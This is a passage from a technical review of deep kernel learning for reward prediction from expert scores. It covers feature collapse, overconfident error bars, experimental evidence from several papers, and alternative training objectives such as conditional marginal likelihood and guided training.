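The third row of the table shows a milder problem. The network correctly places the fifth episode far from both groups, but the prediction's standard deviation is 0.71 instead of 1.00 because grouping the episodes halved the best signal variance. The effect grows with the number of labels. If forty episodes, half scoring 1 and half $-1$, form two groups at the same noise ratio, the best signal variance is only 0.05. An episode unlike any of them would receive a prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so an actual score of 1 or $-1$ would be about 4.5 standard deviations away.

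That result depends on keeping the noise variance at a fixed fraction of the signal variance. If the programmer instead sets a minimum noise variance of 0.01, the best signal variance for the same two groups is close to 1, and unfamiliar episodes get wide error bars again. An episode that the network places in the wrong group would still get narrow error bars.

Variances can also shrink without a neural network. *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) describes ordinary GPs, trained on a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, whose length scale and signal variance sometimes became so small that the fitted curve just connected the data points. Of the four set-ups compared, only the one that combined a strong prior on these parameters with sensible starting values prevented this.

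These cases need different fixes. Multiplying every variance by a constant could help if all the error bars are too narrow, but it can't separate the fifth episode from A and B, because episodes with identical features still have identical error bars after the scaling.

### Feature collapse in deep kernel learning

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how a network can map new inputs to the same features as training data. Its first example is a two-dimensional classification problem in which each class is a round blob of points. It also shows where the network maps a grid of points unrelated to either class. An unconstrained network maps the plane onto a single line, and a marked point that started far from both blobs ends up on top of the data for one class. Any uncertainty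 measure based on distances between these features would give that point low uncertainty.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' second illustration uses the two-moons dataset, in which the classes form interlocking crescents. A good model should be certain on the crescents and uncertain between them and far from both. An ordinary neural network was certain everywhere except along the boundary between its predicted classes. A DKL model with a plain, fully connected feature extractor was also certain far from the data, despite its GP. When they constrained the feature extractor to approximately preserve distances between inputs, the model's uncertainty was close to ideal.

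These are small classification problems, and the second measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, whereas a reward predictor would use the predictive variance. They show that collapse can happen, but not how often it would happen with scored episodes.

### The determinant argument

Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain why training would produce such features by starting from the $-N/2$ result of Ober and colleagues. They conclude from it that only the determinant of $\hat{K} + sI$ is left to reduce. If two training inputs have the same features, their rows in the correlation matrix $\hat{K}$ are identical, so its determinant is zero. Noise keeps the determinant of $\hat{K} + sI$ above zero, but training can reduce the noise too. As the two inputs' features approach each other and the noise ratio approaches zero, the logarithm of the determinant falls without limit.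 They conclude that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit, and that only the network's finite capacity prevents this in practice. They expect the same problem when training with the ELBO, since it is close to the log marginal likelihood when there are enough inducing points.

The paper's main text refers to collinear features, which could be misleading. With a squared-exponential kernel, features spaced widely along a line are almost uncorrelated, so the determinant of their kernel matrix is close to 1. It approaches zero when features nearly coincide relative to the length scale. The determinant therefore doesn't fully explain why the two-blob network squeezed the plane onto a line.

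The argument also relies on the step that Wilson and colleagues disputed in 2025. Their objection applies here too, because the best signal variance changes as the features move. A narrower version still holds, because in the four-episode example, merging episodes with equal scores can raise the marginal likelihood without limit as the noise shrinks.

The proof also does not show that the objective pushes distant inputs onto training features. The marginal likelihood, including its determinant, depends only on episodes the expert has scored, so it can affect new episodes only indirectly, through what the network learns to ignore. Suppose A and B differ in the robot's speed and path, but the network gives them the same features. The network ignores that difference and may ignore larger ones, so it could also give those features to a new episode in which the robot moves fast enough to throw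 the cup. This is plausible, but whether it happens depends on the network and the data.

Other parts of the account do not depend on the disputed step. Under the variance formula, a new input with the same features as a training input always gets the same confidence as that training input, whatever objective produced the features. The two illustrations are observations, as are the near-perfect correlations Ober and colleagues found in their problem with one input variable. They describe feature collapse as one way a network can over-correlate its data.

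Later papers repeat this explanation. Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, write that deep kernel GPs "notoriously" tend towards feature collapse and hence overconfidence. They attribute this to the interaction between deep learning and the marginal likelihood. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* also names feature collapse and the loss of distance awareness. Both papers cite the 2021 papers for this, so they show that the explanation is widely accepted but add little independent evidence.

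### Collapse in networks trained without a GP

Networks without a GP also compress their features. Neural collapse, first described in 2020, occurs when a classifier keeps training after its training error reaches zero. The features of each class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) treats neural collapse and feature collapse as related but distinct. In neural collapse, training draws together inputs of the same class, while feature collapse can also bring together unrelated inputs. In the paper's example, a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a mouse. An early layer keeps the mouse well apart from the cats, but the last layer before the output places it among them, and the network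 confidently classifies it as a cat.

Neural collapse can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, so it does not always lead to confident wrong predictions. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of one image classifier. The degree of neural collapse had a correlation of 0.77 with success at detecting images from four other datasets, and $-0.60$ with how well the features transferred to new classes. Tighter clusters leave more empty space between classes, and an image from another dataset that falls in this space is easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

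Two papers from 2026 are less encouraging. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse when a training penalty pulled features towards the centre of their class. However, its preferred method rescales all features to the same length, and the paper says this also induces early collapse, so the result is not evidence against every form of neural collapse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that neural collapse helps classification but makes networks insensitive to simple geometric structures. These findings are compatible with those of Harun and colleagues if some unfamiliar inputs fall between the clusters and others fall inside them. The tightness of the training clusters does not determine where an unfamiliar input will fall.

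Collapse can coexist with good accuracy on familiar data, since neural collapse normally appears in classifiers that work well. An accurate model can also fail completely to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an unconstrained DKL model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and it classified 93.6% of test images correctly. But its uncertainty did not distinguish these images from photographs of house numbers. In random pairs of one image from each set, the house number had the higher uncertainty 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. A second unconstrained DKL design had almost the same accuracy, 93.7%, but ranked 87.6% of pairs correctly. Feature collapse would explain the first model's failure, although the ranking score alone does not show where the house numbers landed among the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues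 also point out that test log-likelihood on familiar data can't reveal this kind of failure.

A reward predictor outputs a number instead of a class, so collapse in regression is the closer comparison. In regression collapse, the features of a network that predicts $n$ numbers concentrate in an $n$-dimensional subspace. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the actions of five simulated robots and found that collapsed networks had higher test errors. The features of collapsed networks typically varied in fewer independent ways than the actions they predicted. Stronger weight decay made collapse more likely. But when a network had not collapsed and the data were scarce or noisy, reducing the dimension of its features could lower its error.

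Rangamani and Unal (2026) view collapse more favourably in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*. They found it in several layers of well-trained networks, including one that estimated a person's age from a photograph. Collapsed networks also recovered the true number of dimensions when their targets were strongly correlated, which they take as a sign that the solutions generalise. The two studies may differ because Andriopoulos and colleagues observed features with fewer dimensions than the targets, while features that match the targets may lose nothing needed for the prediction. Both studies minimised squared error without a GP, so the complexity penalty can't be the only cause of collapse.

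If regression collapse occurred in a reward predictor with one score per episode, $n$ would be 1, and the features would lie close to a line. If the scored episodes were spread along that line from worst to best, a new episode placed between them would be close to a scored one, and the GP would be confident about it however strange the recording was. The predictor could flag only episodes placed beyond the worst or best scored episode, where the predicted score would be outside the range of the training scores. This is an inference from networks trained on thousands of examples, and a few dozen scored episodes might produce different features.

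## How badly does it fail in experiments, and when does it work?

The mechanisms above show that DKL can make confident errors, but not how often it makes them or how large they are. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Ober and colleagues published in 2021, which compared DKL with a GP alone and a neural network alone. None of their data were rewards, so any conclusion about reward predictors is an inference.

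### One input and 200 points

The simplest experiment used the one-input problem from the over-correlation argument. The feature extractor had layers of 100, 50 and 2 units, for a total of 5,352 weights and biases with only 200 data points. This was still smaller than the network DKL's inventors had proposed for a dataset of that size. Ober and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps on the exact marginal likelihood, without weight decay.

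The plain GP produced a smooth curve that fitted the data well. The DKL curve was jagged and swung wildly outside the range of the data. A plain network of the same depth, trained on squared error for the same number of steps, overfitted slightly but less than DKL, so adding a GP made the network worse on this problem.

Training was also unstable. The marginal likelihood spiked repeatedly, and different starting weights led to different curves, some of which generalised better than others. Reducing the learning rate tenfold helped only slightly. On a smaller subsample of the same data, the overfitting was substantially worse and the learned correlations were even higher. This is discouraging for a reward predictor trained on a few dozen labels, although its inputs are episodes, which are much more complicated than the single numbers used here.

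### Five regression datasets

Ober and colleagues then tested DKL and the plain network on five standard regression datasets, splitting each at random 20 times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. The two models had the same depth and the same small weight decay. They trained DKL on the exact marginal likelihood for the two smallest datasets, and on the ELBO with 1,000 inducing points for the other three. Full-batch training uses the whole training set for every update, while minibatch training uses a small random sample.

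| Dataset | Examples | Plain GP | Network, full batch | Network, minibatch | DKL, full batch | DKL, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 506 | −0.33 | −132.41 | −5.61 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.62 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Power | 9,568 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Kin40K | 40,000 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Protein | 45,730 | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.14 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

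*Average test log-likelihood per example. Higher is better.*

The most severe failures were on Boston, a house-price prediction task. Errors are scaled so that always predicting the average price gives an RMSE of about 1. Full-batch DKL had an RMSE of 0.00 on the training data and 0.41 on the test data, while the plain GP had 0.39 and 0.37. DKL's test predictions were only slightly less accurate than the GP's, but its test log-likelihood was −67.6, compared with −0.33 for the GP. To score this badly with the same test error and equal error bars everywhere, a model would need a predicted standard deviation of about 0.035, a twelfth of its typical error.

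The Energy dataset, which covers the heating needs of buildings, shows even more clearly that a model can be accurate and still overconfident. Full-batch DKL had a test RMSE of 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the plain GP, but its log-likelihood was far lower. Someone who checked only the RMSE would have chosen DKL and relied on error bars that were much too narrow.

The plain network's score of −132 on Boston complicates the claim that DKL overfits more than an ordinary network. A plain network has no predictive variance, so Ober and colleagues gave it a single noise level estimated from its training errors. These were about 0.02, while its test errors were about 0.39. With full-batch training, DKL had a higher test log-likelihood than the network on Boston and Kin40K, and a lower one on Energy, Power and Protein. Adding a GP can therefore make a network's confidence worse, as the 2021 paper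 says, but it did not always.

These failures could not be detected from the marginal likelihood, which was higher for DKL than for the plain GP. On Boston, its logarithm per training example was 2.47 for full-batch DKL and −1.66 for the plain GP, so on average DKL gave each training label about 62 times the probability density. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the GP's figure is an ELBO computed with 100 inducing points, which is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The comparison is fairer on Power and Protein, where all three GP-based models used the ELBO with 1,000 inducing points. On Protein, the ELBO per example was −0.32 for full-batch DKL, −0.35 for minibatch DKL and −1.06 for the plain GP, while the test log-likelihoods were in the opposite order.

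On four of the five datasets, full-batch DKL had the highest training objective of the three GP-based models but the lowest test log-likelihood, so choosing a model by marginal likelihood would have meant choosing the worst one. On the fifth, Kin40K, minibatch DKL was best on both measures.

### Training on small batches

Switching to minibatches improved DKL's test log-likelihood on all five datasets. The batches contained 32 examples for Boston and Energy and 100 for the others. Minibatch DKL was the best model on Energy, Power and Kin40K. It still did worse than a plain GP on Boston and Protein.

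A gradient computed from a small sample differs randomly from the gradient for the full dataset, so successive updates push the weights in slightly different directions. This noise makes it harder to reach a solution that needs very precise weights, and in ordinary networks it often improves performance on new data. Researchers call the effect implicit regularisation because it comes from the training procedure, not from a term in the objective. Ober and colleagues attribute DKL's practical success mainly to this effect. Noisy gradients may make it especially hard to reach solutions that depend on tiny differences between almost identical features, but their experiments did not test this.

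The full-batch and minibatch models also differed in more than batch size. On Boston and Energy, the full-batch models used exact GPs, while the minibatch models used 100 inducing points, so part of the large improvement on Boston could come from the approximation. On the three larger datasets the approximation was the same, but the computing budget limited full-batch training to 8,000 updates, compared with about 58,000 for minibatch training on Kin40K. This may be why full-batch DKL had the lower ELBO on Kin40K, 1.41 compared with 2.62. A model that had not finished training would also have had less opportunity to overfit.

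### Faces and photographs

The image experiments isolate the effect of batch size better, because Ober and colleagues kept the number of updates and the approximation the same. The regression task is to estimate a person's age from a photograph, with 20,000 training examples. They trained a standard image network on the ages by minimising squared error, then added a GP with 1,000 inducing points. In one version they froze the network and trained only the GP. In the other they fitted the GP first, then trained the network and the GP jointly on the ELBO. They also gave the plain network extra training, so that additional updates alone could not explain an improvement.

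DKL was hard to fit without that first stage of training. On CIFAR-10, DKL trained from scratch classified 63% of test images correctly, while the other models reached 78% or 79%. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 50 reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

They then raised the batch size from 100 to 200 for faces and to 500 for CIFAR-10. They also repeated the experiment with data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images.

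| Data | Joint training | Frozen network with GP | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −4.74 → −10.43 | −7.55 → −5.36 | −53.72 → −48.48 |
| Faces, augmented | −0.76 → −1.55 | −0.92 → −0.63 | −1.22 → −2.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.13 → −1.45 | −1.14 → −1.07 | −2.30 → −2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.64 → −0.84 | −0.68 → −0.67 | −0.90 → −1.38 |

*Test log-likelihood with the smaller batch and then the larger batch, averaged over three runs.*

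Joint training did worse with the larger batch in all four rows, although it fitted its objective at least as well. For faces without augmentation, the ELBO per example rose from 1.03 to 1.43 while the test log-likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43. The test RMSE improved from 0.38 to 0.34, so the predictions became more accurate but also more overconfident. With augmentation, the ELBO rose for faces and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, it was already close to zero and didn't visibly change.

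Joint training had a higher average log-likelihood than the frozen network in every row with the smaller batch, and a lower one in every row with the larger batch. For faces without augmentation, the frozen network's score of −5.36 has a standard error of 4.78, so that row alone doesn't establish that freezing was better. On CIFAR-10, where the standard errors are about 0.02 or less, the larger batch clearly hurt joint training.

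The number of features also affected whether freezing or joint training did better. With five features instead of ten and a batch size of 100, the frozen face model had a test log-likelihood of 0.37, almost the same as its training value of 0.38, while joint training had a test value of −2.61. Freezing also did better with two features, but joint training had the higher average with 10, 20 or 50. These tests don't give a simple rule for when to freeze the network, since changing either the batch size or the number of features could reverse the ranking.

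Ober and colleagues also conclude that DKL depends on small batches more than plain networks do. The first row supports this, because the plain network improved slightly with the larger batch. But in the other three rows, the plain network's log-likelihood fell by more than DKL's. So their image results are good evidence that larger batches can make DKL overconfident, but they give little support to the claim that DKL is more sensitive to batch size than plain networks are.

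A smaller classification test without minibatches had similar results. It used 5,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, and every model started from the same trained network. Further full-batch training of DKL reached a low loss but overfitted significantly, while further training of the plain network did not reduce its test accuracy. The frozen version had the highest loss and, by a small margin, the best accuracy. Since all the models had the same starting point, the harm came from continuing to train the network on the DKL objective.

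### Later experiments

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks*, repeated the one-dimensional experiment with only 20 noisy points generated from a GP. The training inputs lay between −7 and 7, and the test inputs between −12 and 12. The DKL model had a small feature extractor, with layers of 64 and 32 units, and was trained on the full dataset for 1,000 steps. Its predictions outside the training range were biased and overconfident, while an exact GP behaved well. This replication comes from a different research group and has about as many labels as a small set of scored episodes. But it covers only one artificial problem, and the paper shows the result as a plot without measuring calibration.

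Zhao and colleagues also tested minibatch DKL on six standard datasets, using 64 inducing points and batches of 512. On a 1,599-example wine dataset, DKL's test log-likelihood fell from −1.24 to −1.42 as the number of features rose from 16 to 256, while the plain network's stayed close to −1.2. They attribute the decline to having too few inducing points for so many features, which is a different problem from over-correlation. The wine training set filled only two and a half batches, so the gradients were probably much less noisy than in the tests with batches of 32.

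The paper's other results were mixed. With 16 features, DKL scored −1.12 on a gas-sensor dataset and the plain network scored −4.75. On medical data from people with Parkinson's disease, DKL scored −4.61 and the network −3.50. The scores varied so much between test sets that neither difference is conclusive. The paper's purpose was to introduce a competing model, and DKL might have done better with settings chosen for it. Still, the results suggest that training with minibatches does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates.

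Zhu, Yuchi and Xie (2025), in *Scalable Deep Basis Kernel Gaussian Processes*, found a related failure with 20,000 training points. Their kernel sums products of a network's outputs, so the number of outputs limits its rank, which is the number of independent curves its functions can combine. Full-batch training on the marginal likelihood pushed the kernel towards rank one. A rank-one kernel allows only multiples of a single curve, so the model can be uncertain about the curve's size but not its shape. The Boston dataset is far smaller, which suggests that adding labels does not always prevent a flexible kernel from collapsing.

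The same experiment is weaker evidence about standard DKL. The noise in the data varied with the input, and exact DKL failed to learn this variation. An ordinary GP assumes the same noise everywhere, so the failure could come from that assumption rather than overfitting. Zhu and colleagues obtained better error bars for their own kernel by training on minibatches with an objective that targets predictions directly, so the improvement could come from the minibatches, the objective, or both.

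### The case for full-batch training

DKL's inventors dispute that minibatches are essential. In their 2025 reply, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues write that full-batch training regularly performs well for regression and classification, "even in online learning with small datasets". As an example, they cite *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which Wilson co-wrote with Li and Rudner.

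Bayesian optimisation searches for the input that maximises a function when each measurement is slow or expensive. For example, it can search for the manufacturing settings that make a material work best. A statistical model, called the surrogate, predicts the function from the values measured so far. An algorithm uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose which inputs to measure next, then adds the results to the training data. The datasets are small, as in reward prediction from a few expert scores.

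Li and colleagues compared DKL with a plain GP and several kinds of Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as uncertain. They trained DKL models with three layers of 128 units on the marginal likelihood. Most problems began with 5 to 50 measurements, and the high-dimensional ones with 100. Standard benchmarks of this kind rarely exceed about 600 measurements. Li and colleagues ran each comparison ten times and recorded the best value each model found.

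DKL matched the plain GP on Branin, a test function with two inputs, and on a related problem with two objectives. It did poorly on Ackley, which has many local peaks and had ten inputs in this experiment. The abstract calls DKL "relatively competitive", but it ranked among the weaker models overall, below the plain GP. One of DKL's inventors co-wrote the study, so bias against DKL is unlikely to explain the low ranking.

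Li and colleagues report that network-based models, among which they include DKL, found better values than plain GPs on the high-dimensional problems. Recordings of episodes are also high-dimensional, so a plain GP on the raw recording could be a poor alternative to DKL. But the best model on the high-dimensional problems was a GP whose kernel comes from an infinitely wide network. That kernel is fixed in advance and learns no features from the labels. Li and colleagues suggest that small datasets contain too little information for feature learning to be as useful as a good fixed kernel.

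The study shows that full-batch DKL can be useful with tens or hundreds of labels. It provides less support for DKL's error bars, because it scored each model by the best value found and did not report DKL's calibration. Bayesian optimisation can also correct some confident mistakes. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a very high value, the algorithm will probably measure that input and add the lower result to the training data. When a reward predictor labels thousands of recorded episodes, its confident mistakes are not corrected this way unless the expert checks those episodes.

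Li and colleagues also used held-out data to choose settings for their network-based models, rather than relying on the marginal likelihood alone. At each round, they tried several settings, trained on 80% of the measurements and kept the settings that gave the other 20% the highest likelihood. This may have excluded the most overconfident models. With forty scored episodes, the same procedure would train on 32 and hold out eight.

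Wilson and colleagues accept that DKL is sensitive to the details of training, including the starting weights and numerical stability, and that the best procedure depends on the architecture, the application and the data. This is consistent with the instability in the 2021 experiments, but a user with forty labels can't learn from it which procedure to choose.

### Which conditions matter?

The best-established finding is that a high marginal likelihood does not guarantee good predictions or well-calibrated error bars when training also fits a network. Ober and colleagues observed this on several real datasets, and Wilson and colleagues accept that it can occur. The evidence that full-batch DKL can become badly overconfident is also strong, since two research groups have shown it. Neither measured how often this happens across the tasks people use DKL for.

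Small batches clearly helped in the 2021 experiments, but they may not help with only a few dozen episodes. A batch of 32, the size used for the Boston dataset, would contain most of a forty-episode set. Smaller batches would make the gradients noisier and require inducing points or another approximation. It is unclear whether they would prevent overconfidence with forty labels.

The amount of data also matters, but it doesn't by itself determine whether DKL works. Overfitting worsened when Ober and colleagues subsampled their one-dimensional problem, and their worst results on real data came from their smallest dataset. Yet full-batch DKL was also overconfident on Protein, which has 45,730 examples, while Li and colleagues had some success with far fewer. Li and colleagues used held-out data to choose settings and added new measurements as they went. Either could explain the difference,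 but no experiment here tested them separately.

Label noise may also matter. Ober and colleagues suggest that DKL did well on Kin40K because the data have little noise and are easy for a deep model to fit. On Protein, where every model had a large error, full-batch DKL was the most overconfident. Energy doesn't fit this pattern, since the deep models predicted it very accurately but full-batch DKL was still overconfident. If noise does make the problem worse, expert scores would be difficult to learn from, because a network could memorise the expert's inconsistencies along with the quality of the episodes.

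## Does a different training objective help?

In the 2021 experiments, the models with the highest marginal likelihood often had the worst test log-likelihood. One response is to keep the deep kernel but change the training objective. Researchers have tried scoring predictions on held-out parts of the training set, using a simpler GP to guide training, and adding unlabelled inputs. Training with a GP guide has the best evidence of preventing overconfidence when labels are scarce. With 100 labels or fewer, however, the simpler GP may give equally good error bars on its own.

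### Dropping the early predictions

The marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

All the terms count equally. With forty scored episodes, the first term measures how well the model predicts a score before it has seen any, and the last measures how well it predicts a score from the other 39. The finished predictor will always have all forty scores, so the late terms resemble its actual task much more closely than the early ones. Lotfi and colleagues therefore drop the first $m - 1$ terms and maximise the rest, which they call the conditional log marginal likelihood (CLML):

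$$\text{CLML} = \sum_{i=m}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This equals the log marginal likelihood of all the labels minus that of the first $m - 1$, so it has a closed form for GP regression and training can follow its gradient as before. Keeping only the last term and averaging it over every ordering of the data gives leave-one-out cross-validation.

An experiment with an ordinary GP shows how the early terms can mislead. Lotfi and colleagues generated 50 data points and fitted a kernel with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$, where lower values mean stronger correlations, and deliberately set the noise too high. The model predicted better with $\alpha = 0.001$ when it had up to 15 points, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ when it had 50 or more. The marginal likelihood was higher at $\alpha = 0.001$ because the early terms dominated the sum. The CLML, which predicted the last five points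 from the other 45, followed the test log-likelihood much more closely. When they set the noise correctly, both objectives worked adequately.

Lotfi and colleagues then trained deep kernels on random subsets of standard regression datasets, with 100 to 700 training points. The feature extractor had layers of 50, 50 and 2 units, and the CLML scored predictions of the last 10% of the labels from the first 90%. With few training points, the CLML gave a lower test error than the marginal likelihood, and the gap closed as the training set grew. It also gave better test log-likelihoods at one of the smaller sizes, given as 100 points in one place in the paper and 300 in another. The results are plotted on a separate scale for each dataset and compare the two objectives only with each other, so they do not show whether either gave better error bars than a plain GP.

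The benefit was less certain on new tasks. When models estimated the angle of a face for people not in the training set, the CLML reduced the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.066 with a squared-exponential kernel, but the second figure has a standard error of 0.08. When models trained on one collection of handwritten characters and classified another, the CLML raised accuracy with two kernels and lowered it slightly with a third, from 75.97% to 75.64%. The paper's claim that the CLML consistently did better is therefore a little too strong.

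### The conditional version can still overfit

The CLML helps with what Lotfi and colleagues call underfitting, where the marginal likelihood rejects a good setting because that setting also allows many functions that would not have produced the data. They treat overfitting as a separate failure and did not propose the CLML as a cure for it. The CLML does not prevent overfitting, because training still adjusts the parameters to fit the labels the model is supposed to predict. In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues also recommend the CLML for reducing underfitting.

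The four-episode example shows why the warning matters. Episodes A and B score 1, C and D score −1, and the kernel either treats all four as unrelated or groups them by score. Suppose we use the CLML to evaluate predictions of B and D given A and C, with the kernel parameters and noise from the earlier calculation.

| Terms | All unrelated | Grouped by score | Advantage of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
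| Predicting A and C | −2.84 | −3.14 | −0.30 |
| Predicting B and D | −2.84 | 2.77 | 5.60 |
| All four | −5.68 | −0.37 | 5.30 |

*Log-probability densities. Some differences do not match the rounded figures exactly.*

The CLML favours the spurious grouping slightly more than the marginal likelihood does, because the terms that the CLML drops count against the grouping. Dropping them raises the grouping's advantage from 5.30 to 5.60.

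Lotfi and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary GPs. They generated 100 datasets with a true length scale of 4 and estimated it from increasing numbers of points. Training with either objective overestimated the length scale, especially with fewer than 20 points, and the two curves were very similar.

### A simpler GP as a guide

*Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya, 2023) adds a penalty for being confident where a simpler model, the guide, is not. The guide is a GP based on an infinitely wide neural network, the kind of model that did best on the high-dimensional problems in the study by Li and colleagues. As the layers of a network with random weights become wider, the distribution of functions it represents approaches a GP whose kernel one can calculate directly. The guide has only a few adjustable parameters, such as the noise variance and output scale,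 so it has little room to overfit.

Each training step has three parts:

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into two halves, $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$.
2. Use $\mathcal{D}_1$ to predict every example in $\mathcal{D}_2$, once with the deep kernel and once with the guide.
3. Update the deep kernel to reduce the loss below, averaged over $\mathcal{D}_2$.

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(f_*)}\left[-\log p(y_* \mid f_*)\right] + \beta \, \text{KL}\left(q(f_*) \,\|\, p(f_*)\right)$$

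Here $q(f_*)$ is the deep kernel's prediction for the true value $f_*$, and $p(f_*)$ is the guide's. The first term penalises predictions that do not fit the label $y_*$, and the KL divergence penalises departures from the guide. Let $r$ be the deep kernel's standard deviation divided by the guide's, and let $d$ be the difference between their means, measured in the guide's standard deviations. The divergence is then

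$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r^2 + d^2 - 1\right) - \ln r$$

Suppose the guide predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the deep kernel predicts 1. If the deep kernel's standard deviation is also 1, the divergence is 0.5. If that standard deviation is instead 0.05, the divergence is 3.0, so most of the penalty comes from the deep kernel's confidence.

At $\beta = 0$ the deep kernel learns only to predict the other half of the labels, and as the weight $\beta$ grows it increasingly imitates the guide. At $\beta = 1$ the loss can't fall below the label's negative log-probability density under the guide. In the four-episode example, a guide that treats the episodes as unrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, sets this limit at 1.42 per episode. A model that always predicts the average can reach 1.71, so memorising the scores can lower the loss by at most a further 0.29 per episode. The marginal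 likelihood, by contrast, could improve without limit as the noise shrank.

The loss has a drawback for a predictor that needs to flag unfamiliar episodes. At $\beta = 1$, minimising it is equivalent to matching what the guide would predict after seeing the label as well. If the guide's variance is $\sigma_p^2$, the target variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2\,\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

which is always below the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. With a noise variance of 0.1, it is 0.091 when the guide's variance is 1 and 0.0091 when the guide's variance is 0.01. After adding the noise, the standard deviations for a score are 0.44 and 0.33, even though the guide knows far less in the first case. This limit applies only to the labelled examples used in training. The variance for a new episode can still be larger if its features are far from theirs, but the loss does not directly train the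 model to place it there.

### Results from 50 to 800 labels

Achituve and colleagues tested guided training on two regression datasets, Buzz and CTSlice, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained their standard DKL models with the marginal likelihood. The table shows the average test log-likelihood over ten random seeds. The brackets show the RMSE for the regression datasets and the percentage accuracy for CIFAR-10.

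| Data and model | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzz, DKL | −421 (1.61) | −336 (1.38) | −178 (1.39) | −136 (1.34) | −114 (1.09) |
| Buzz, plain GP | −1.61 (1.30) | −1.36 (1.10) | −1.09 (0.90) | −0.97 (0.79) | −0.89 (0.72) |
| Buzz, guide | −1.29 (1.06) | −1.18 (0.98) | −1.09 (0.91) | −1.00 (0.86) | −0.94 (0.81) |
| Buzz, guided DKL | −1.23 (0.86) | −1.14 (0.77) | −1.08 (0.77) | −1.01 (0.71) | −0.95 (0.67) |
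| CTSlice, DKL | −283 (20.07) | −518 (13.10) | −459 (8.18) | −285 (7.22) | −246 (5.70) |
| CTSlice, plain GP | −4.53 (22.34) | −4.52 (22.33) | −4.42 (20.21) | −3.77 (10.84) | −3.14 (7.61) |
| CTSlice, guide | −3.94 (12.35) | −3.75 (10.25) | −3.58 (8.89) | −3.39 (7.57) | −3.15 (6.25) |
| CTSlice, guided DKL | −3.92 (11.73) | −3.64 (9.05) | −3.45 (7.73) | −3.20 (5.98) | −2.99 (4.87) |
| CIFAR-10, DKL | −2.61 (20.26) | −2.73 (24.67) | −2.58 (33.65) | −2.36 (40.96) | −2.13 (48.57) |
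| CIFAR-10, guide | −2.23 (18.87) | −2.14 (22.47) | −2.02 (28.94) | −1.92 (34.39) | −1.80 (38.73) |
| CIFAR-10, guided DKL | −2.29 (19.35) | −2.08 (26.53) | −1.83 (36.45) | −1.66 (42.97) | −1.49 (49.75) |

Standard DKL was severely overconfident on both regression datasets at every size, so three research groups have now reported the problem. On CIFAR-10 with up to 400 labels, standard DKL scored worse than the −2.30 it would have got by giving each of the ten classes equal probability. Guided training removed the extreme failures on all three datasets. It also had lower error than standard DKL at every size on the regression datasets, and higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 or more labels.

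With 50 labels, however, most of the improvement in log-likelihood comes from the guide. On the regression datasets, guided DKL and the guide differed by less than the variation between seeds, and on CIFAR-10 the guide was slightly better. Achituve and colleagues also measured calibration on CIFAR-10 and found that guided DKL was the best calibrated model with 200 or more labels, but the guide was better calibrated with 50 or 100. An expert with forty scored episodes might therefore get equally trustworthy error bars from the guide without training a network. The reason to use the deep kernel with so few labels is its accuracy. On Buzz with 50 labels, its RMSE was 0.86, compared with 1.06 for the guide.

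A plain GP is sometimes enough. On Buzz, it had a higher log-likelihood than guided DKL with 400 or 800 labels. On three smaller datasets, each split 90/10 into training and test data, the plain GP scored higher than guided DKL on Boston (−2.39 vs. −2.47) and Concrete (−2.90 vs. −2.92) but lower on Energy (−0.51 vs. −0.31). But on CTSlice, which has 384 input features, the plain GP's error hardly changed between 50 and 100 labels, which suggests that it was predicting little more than the average. Recordings of episodes have even more inputs, so they may resemble CTSlice more than Boston.

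### Held-out predictions without the guide

Achituve and colleagues also trained with each part of the loss alone. Their purely predictive version uses half the labels to predict the other half, with no penalty for departing from the guide. It resembles the CLML, but it draws a new split at every step and scores each held-out label separately rather than jointly.

| Objective | Boston | Energy | Concrete |
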